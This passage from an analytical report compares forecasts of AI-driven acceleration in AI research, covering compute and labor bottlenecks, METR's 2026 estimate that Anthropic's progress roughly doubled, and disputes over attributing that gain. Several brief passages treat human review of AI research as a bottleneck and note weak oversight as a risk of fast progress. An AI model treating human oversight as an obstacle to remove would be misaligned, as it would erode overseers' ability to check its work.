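| What the estimate measures | Efficiency gain per year | Implied returns |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on a science test | 3.2x | 1.36 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | 2.7x | 1.15 |
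| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5x | 1.07 |
| Language model gains that don't depend on the size of the training run | 1.1x | 0.10 |

If progress with fixed chips matched the last row, efficiency would fall far short of what an explosion needs. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%.

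The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out the compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It also assumes people always do some tasks, so it can't describe full automation. Research taste beyond the best human level counts only as an efficiency gain, which rules out the taste-driven explosion in the AI Futures Model.

### Where the feedback loop could weaken

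Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a formula for how people, AI and compute combine. They ask how strongly an improvement in AI feeds into the next one, and multiply three numbers:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and find that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points therefore have to double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point.

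Their rough estimate of the actual effect is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, which works out to about 9% per point when spread over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high, and Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 would lower the estimate to about 3%. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. However, the group expects the effect per point to be rising, so an average over the whole period is a poor guide to the newest models.

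The paper then adds inputs that could weaken the loop. People may remain necessary for some research. Experiments and the AI researchers themselves may need more chips than the company has. Data could also run short, which most of the other models leave out. Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, which might be hard to keep improving, while others argue that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data.

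Cunningham and colleagues don't rank these constraints, partly because companies don't publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labor. They show how an acceleration might start and then stop. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI gets much better at improving only one of them. Even if that stage eventually needed no compute, training would still take half as much as before, and progress would stall until AI could improve the other stage too. They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less with new architectures.

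Revenue from better models can also ease constraints by paying for more chips and data. A company with this revenue could get past a compute shortage that would stop the company with fixed hardware in Forethought's models, though building chips and data centers takes time.

### What the evidence supports

Chan and colleagues review the case for a software-driven explosion and sort the obstacles by how much is known about each. Eth and Davidson helped write the paper, so it isn't an independent check on Forethought's work, but its other writers include critics of simple versions of the argument and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

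| Possible obstacle | What Chan and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|
| Ideas getting harder to find | Probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, on limited data |
| Compute for experiments | Mixed evidence |
| Data | Depends on the field |
| Tasks that are hard to automate | Needn't prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, on indirect evidence |
| Slow processes such as training | No direct evidence |

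On ideas, they use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, before any reduction for compute. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. On data, they cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace after 2028. AI research may be less exposed to a data shortage than fields such as biology, because an AI can test a change to a training program and learn from the result, whereas biologists must wait for slower, noisier experiments.

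Elsewhere, the paper lists weak human oversight as a risk that results from fast progress. If a company insisted on strong review, the review would instead be an obstacle to progress.

### The forecasts side by side

The table covers the main published models and accounts, including those from earlier sections. In some of them, the constraints act together, so their order is less strict than it looks in the table.

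| Forecast | Binds first | Binds next | Binds last | Not modeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Coding labor | Experiment compute and latency | Limits of research taste | Human review, data |
| AI Futures Model | Coding labor | Experiment compute | Research taste, as ideas get harder | Human review, data, latency other than training time |
| Kwa's simpler model | Tasks left to people, together with compute | No later step | No later step | Research taste, human review, latency |
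| Anthropic's June 2026 essay | Human review, after coding | Choosing experiments | Compute | Gives an expected order, not a model |
| Full Takeoff Model and GATE | Tasks left to people | Compute | Physical limits | Human review as a separate task |
| Jones | Tasks left to people | Still those tasks | Still those tasks | How fast AI takes over tasks |
| Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden | Harder ideas, offset by more AI labor | Experiment compute and training time | Physical limits | All human work |
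| Forethought's compute note | AI labor | Experiment compute | Physical limits | Human review |
| Whitfill and Wu, if experiments must be near frontier size | Experiment compute | Still experiment compute | Still experiment compute | Human review, latency |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | AI labor in 80% of simulations, tasks left to people in the rest | No later step | No later step | Experiment compute, latency, full automation |
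| Cunningham and colleagues | People, compute or data | No set order | No set order | Latency, human review as a separate task |
| Chan and colleagues | Any of five obstacles | No set order | No set order | Human review as an obstacle |

Only Anthropic's account treats human review as an early bottleneck. The numerical models either start after people have left the research process or count reviewing as part of human labor or taste. Review is missing from the forecasts because of how their builders defined the work, so its absence is not evidence that people can check results quickly enough.

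The AI Futures Model and Forethought differ on when compute becomes the bottleneck, though they nearly agree on how easily labor can replace it. The difference comes from the kind of labor AI adds. In the AI Futures Model, AI first becomes a superb coder while people still choose the experiments, and the returns to extra coders diminish quickly. In Forethought's models, AI chooses experiments well from the start, so it gets more out of the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's version makes compute the first bottleneck because it assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

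Jones and Tadepalli disagree about how long people remain the bottleneck because only Tadepalli assumes that AI takes over more tasks as it improves. Evidence on how quickly AI takes over the tasks that are hardest to hand off, such as review and research direction, would do the most to settle the disagreement.

Forecasters also model research taste in incompatible ways. In the AI Futures Model, taste multiplies everything else, so a company with abundant AI coders would be severely held back if its AIs had mediocre taste. The same company would hardly be slowed in Kwa's model, which leaves taste out.

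Researchers disagree about whether there will be an explosion mostly because they disagree about how much past improvement in algorithms depended on growing compute. Their adjustments for this range from halving r to reducing it almost to zero.

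## How the forecasts compare with what happened in 2026

Forecasters had almost no data from inside a company where AI did much of the research until METR supplied some in November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

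### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
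| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the recent rise is a correction, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The result also depends on models that Anthropic hasn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, but the internal models rule that out. The index covers only well-specified tasks, and scores on many of its benchmarks are close to the maximum.

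METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is the most relevant finding for the order of bottlenecks, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the details on bottlenecks. Anthropic did so because the evidence might help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the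 redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Some input still limits research at Anthropic, as one always does, but METR expects the company to be able to keep increasing it.

Anthropic's estimates of the speedup from AI rose during the year. In April, it estimated that the speedup was well below 2x. In August, it publicly described a large speedup that hadn't yet reached 2x, but it was less certain in the private version of its risk report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate in the private version was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also thought a figure above 2x was plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's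 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. The two organizations now roughly agree, but they are using much of the same data.

### Why a fourfold gain might only double the pace

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains than METR measured. In an earlier survey, heavy users of AI reported a median gain of twofold and a mean above threefold, according to a post quoted by the LessWrong user wunan. The median was about fourfold in March 2026. Cotra notes that informal reports had reached about twelvefold by autumn.

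There are good reasons to discount these figures. When METR (2026) reviewed another of Anthropic's staff surveys in May, it concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". People can also misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Kwa recalls that developers in METR's trial from early 2025 thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, though some were new to the tools.

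But a true fourfold speedup of researchers would not quadruple the pace of AI progress. The table below uses Greenblatt's weights for labor and compute and his estimate that two-thirds of AI progress comes from software, and it holds experiment compute fixed.

| Speedup of researchers | Pace of software progress | Overall pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess, March 2026) | 1.27x | 1.18x |
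| 4 (staff median, March 2026) | 2.14x | 1.76x |
| 10 (Cotra's estimate, autumn 2026) | 3.55x | 2.70x |
| 12 (informal staff reports, autumn 2026) | 3.92x | 2.95x |

A fourfold gain for researchers is compatible with METR's doubling because the two figures measure different things, so no extra constraint is needed to explain the gap.

The staff's reports of a twelvefold speedup are harder to reconcile with METR's results. They imply that progress should be almost three times as fast, but METR found that it was about twice as fast, partly for reasons other than AI. The staff may be overestimating the speedup. Or, as Cotra argues, they may need one that large just to keep progress at twice its old pace, because the easy discoveries are running out.

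A shortage of compute would also fit the evidence. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute were 0.5, making researchers twelve times as fast would make software progress only 2.0 times as fast and overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress would be the same if the elasticity were 1 and researchers were really only 3.7 times as fast. Benchmark scores and staff surveys can't distinguish these two cases, but the difference matters for what Anthropic should buy. Doubling experiment compute would speed up software progress by 83% in the first case and by 37% in the second.

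The amount of code Anthropic's engineers merge is somewhat better evidence that the gains are uneven. According to Kwa, merged code per engineer was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic wrote in April that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering, not research judgment. That matches forecasts in which coding speeds up first and human judgment remains a limit for longer.

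### Tadepalli's reply

METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli, who gives part of the credit to extra experiment compute, works out the split with Greenblatt's formula:

software progress = labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers twice as productive and the company buys no more chips, software progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. But each chip is now worth more, because researchers have twice as many ideas to test. If the price of chips doesn't rise, the company should keep buying them until the ratio of chips to labor is back where it started. In this formula, that means doubling research compute, which doubles the speed of software progress.

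The extra labor accounts for 55% of that doubling in proportional terms, and the extra compute for 45%. Tadepalli applied this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, leaving AI with 44% of the total and research compute with 36%. The remaining 20% is unexplained.

The effect is easier to see with a simplified case in which software research has become exactly twice as fast. The three factors multiply:

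1.36 (AI labor) × 1.28 (research compute) × 1.15 (everything else) = 2

AI has to make researchers only about 1.7 times as productive to produce this result. If research compute had grown no faster than before, AI would have to make them about 2.7 times as productive to account for the same 80%. So anyone who ignores the faster growth in compute will overestimate how much AI is helping researchers.

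Tadepalli accepts that the assumption of a constant price is probably wrong. A company has to buy the extra chips or take them from model training and customers, and each option is likely to get more expensive the more chips it needs. A rising price would make the company add less compute, so more of the credit would go to AI. The table shows the effect in his model.

| Rise in the cost of an extra chip each time research compute doubles | AI's share of the gain from labor and compute together | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
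|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15x | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5x | 72% | 57% |
| 2x | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5x | 81% | 64% |

The second column reaches 80% only when the cost rises about 2.5 times with each doubling. Tadepalli considers that increase too steep to justify METR's figure, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article about his post. But the third column passes 50% when the cost rises by only 15%. The claim that AI explains less than half of the acceleration is therefore much more sensitive to the assumed cost increase than the claim that compute explains a good part of it.

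Tadepalli answers two other objections. The first is that Anthropic may not have had time to reallocate its compute. For AI to get 80% of the credit, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, and Tadepalli would be "shocked" if a leading company were that slow with a decision it cares about so much. The second is that labor might matter far more than compute, with weights of perhaps 90 to 10. Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute, which suggests otherwise.

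Outsiders can't know whether METR had already allowed for this. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the cause, but *research* compute may still have grown faster. METR's staff saw much more of Anthropic's data than Tadepalli did, and their reasons for the 80% are redacted.

The question matters in practice because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Meeting it requires progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. The doubling must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra reads METR's evidence as showing that it already has. If Tadepalli is right, it is harder to judge whether the doubling can be attributed to AI automating the research.

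### How buying chips can hide a compute limit

The table compares two hypothetical companies where AI makes researchers four times as productive. One also quadruples its research compute, while the other gets no more chips. The table uses the formula for partial replacement, with Greenblatt's weights.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Pace if labor and compute both quadruple | Pace if only labor quadruples |
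|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 4x | 1.70x |
| 1 | 4x | 2.14x |

The middle column is the same in every row, so when both inputs grow in step, we can't tell from the pace of research how badly the company would do without the extra chips. Someone who knew only that researchers had become four times as productive and research four times as fast might conclude that compute didn't matter, even in the first row, where the AI would have achieved nothing without it. The limit would show up only when the company could no longer buy chips fast enough.

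METR expected no significant bottleneck in experiment compute at Anthropic over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is true, but only because Anthropic can keep adding research compute. If so, compute could be a binding constraint the whole time, meaning that doubling it would help a great deal, without ever appearing on a list of expected problems.

Some comments from Anthropic's staff point the same way. One researcher told METR they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code." Another said that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, which uses ten experiments' worth of chips. These comments roughly match the start of the commonly proposed order, in which the bottleneck moves from coding to compute, except that ideas became scarce at the same time as compute instead of last. Neither comment mentions human review, which Anthropic had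 named as a bottleneck in June. Both are remarks by individual researchers, and the company's product engineers might have answered differently.

In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought draws nearly the opposite lesson about compute. He argues that more labor has already doubled the pace of progress without running into a compute bottleneck. He says this rules out the strongest bottleneck views held by some economists, which imply that faster growth in labor alone should make little difference.

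His argument depends on a premise, stated in a footnote, that compute growth hasn't sped up. If Anthropic's research compute did grow faster alongside its AI labor, then nobody has yet seen what happens when only labor growth speeds up, and the strong views haven't been ruled out. Davidson and Tadepalli therefore disagree mainly about whether Anthropic's compute growth sped up, a fact Anthropic could publish.

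Davidson thinks it quite possible that compute will become a bottleneck a little later, which he says was always the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument. Progress could also slow if many new algorithms work only in ever larger training runs. He now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon automate all of AI research, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow.

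Anthropic has started to publish some relevant figures. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. A record of research compute for each quarter since early 2025, unlike a single snapshot of the compute split, would mostly settle the argument, because it would show whether research compute had grown along with AI labor.

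### What the AI Futures Project got wrong

METR's estimate surprised the AI Futures Project more than almost anyone. If AI causes 80% of a doubling, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the group's model, updated in August, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the real speedup was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

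The August version used a new method to predict when AI would automate coding. Lifland and colleagues had become dissatisfied with METR's time horizon, partly because nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. So they estimated how quickly coding uplift minus one was doubling, and extended that trend. With each doubling, an uplift of 2 would become 3, then 5, then 9. This made them somewhat more confident in their forecasts, but they had to revise them less than three months later.

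In November it used several methods to forecast when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gains that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each benchmark point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
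| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first three methods assume that automation won't speed up progress any further, so their forecasts may be too late, though self-reported gains could make the second one too early. The February date probably deserves the least weight, because it comes from the few simulations that happened to match the surprising current conditions. When the group also required those simulations to match a speedup of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most of those simulations.

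All of the forecasters now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even Kokotajlo gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35–65%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

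The group looked for the cause of the miss in both the model's settings and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion. One clue is that in the median simulation among those that match METR's estimate, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026, more than the group's simpler extrapolation assumes. If that is right, taste may be improving alongside coding rather than after it.

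Another possibility is that each improvement in AI now helps researchers more than earlier ones did. Davidson also thinks that a moderate rise in benchmark scores produced a surprisingly large rise in research labor. But he suggests that some of the faster progress came from AI becoming easier to improve, for example through reinforcement learning, which would have sped up progress even with the same amount of labor.

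If Tadepalli is right, the forecasts were off by less. If AI deserves 44% of the credit for a doubling, it makes progress 1.36 times as fast, not 1.7. That is only slightly above the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz. The forecasters would then have been wrong mostly about how much compute Anthropic would give its researchers.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that quantitative measures of progress were advancing at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, the group's older scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Counting each prediction separately gave a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse method. By July, more data had raised the main estimate to about 75%. At the original 65%, the scenario's takeoff, from automated coding to superintelligence,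 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The world was behind AI 2027 in the July grading and five months ahead of it in the November comparison, partly because the two measure different things. The grading covers a mixture of quantitative predictions, while the November comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI progress. Both results can be right if AI became useful for research at a lower level of general capability than the scenario expected. The November figure may also be too high, for the reasons Tadepalli gives.

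### Tasks without a score

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, METR updated its measurements of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reports that the trend on tasks with checkable answers is still exponential, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgment.

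On one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. On another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation task matters most for the order of bottlenecks, because a good evaluation provides the ground truth a company needs before it can train AI on research skills that have no score. If AI can't yet design good evaluations, people have to build each new test, and AI will improve fastest at whatever people have already learned to measure. METR's staff are a small group with particular needs, so an evaluation they wouldn't use might still have helped someone else. But a complete failure on this task is a stronger result than models' near-chance scores at choosing between research proposals, because experts' preferences between the proposals were unreliable.

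These results also limit what the Anthropic assessment can show. METR measured a doubling on well-specified tasks, but the November update suggests that progress on such tasks is a poor guide to progress on other tasks. A company could get twice as good at improving benchmark scores each year while getting better much more slowly at choosing a research direction or telling whether a new model is safe.
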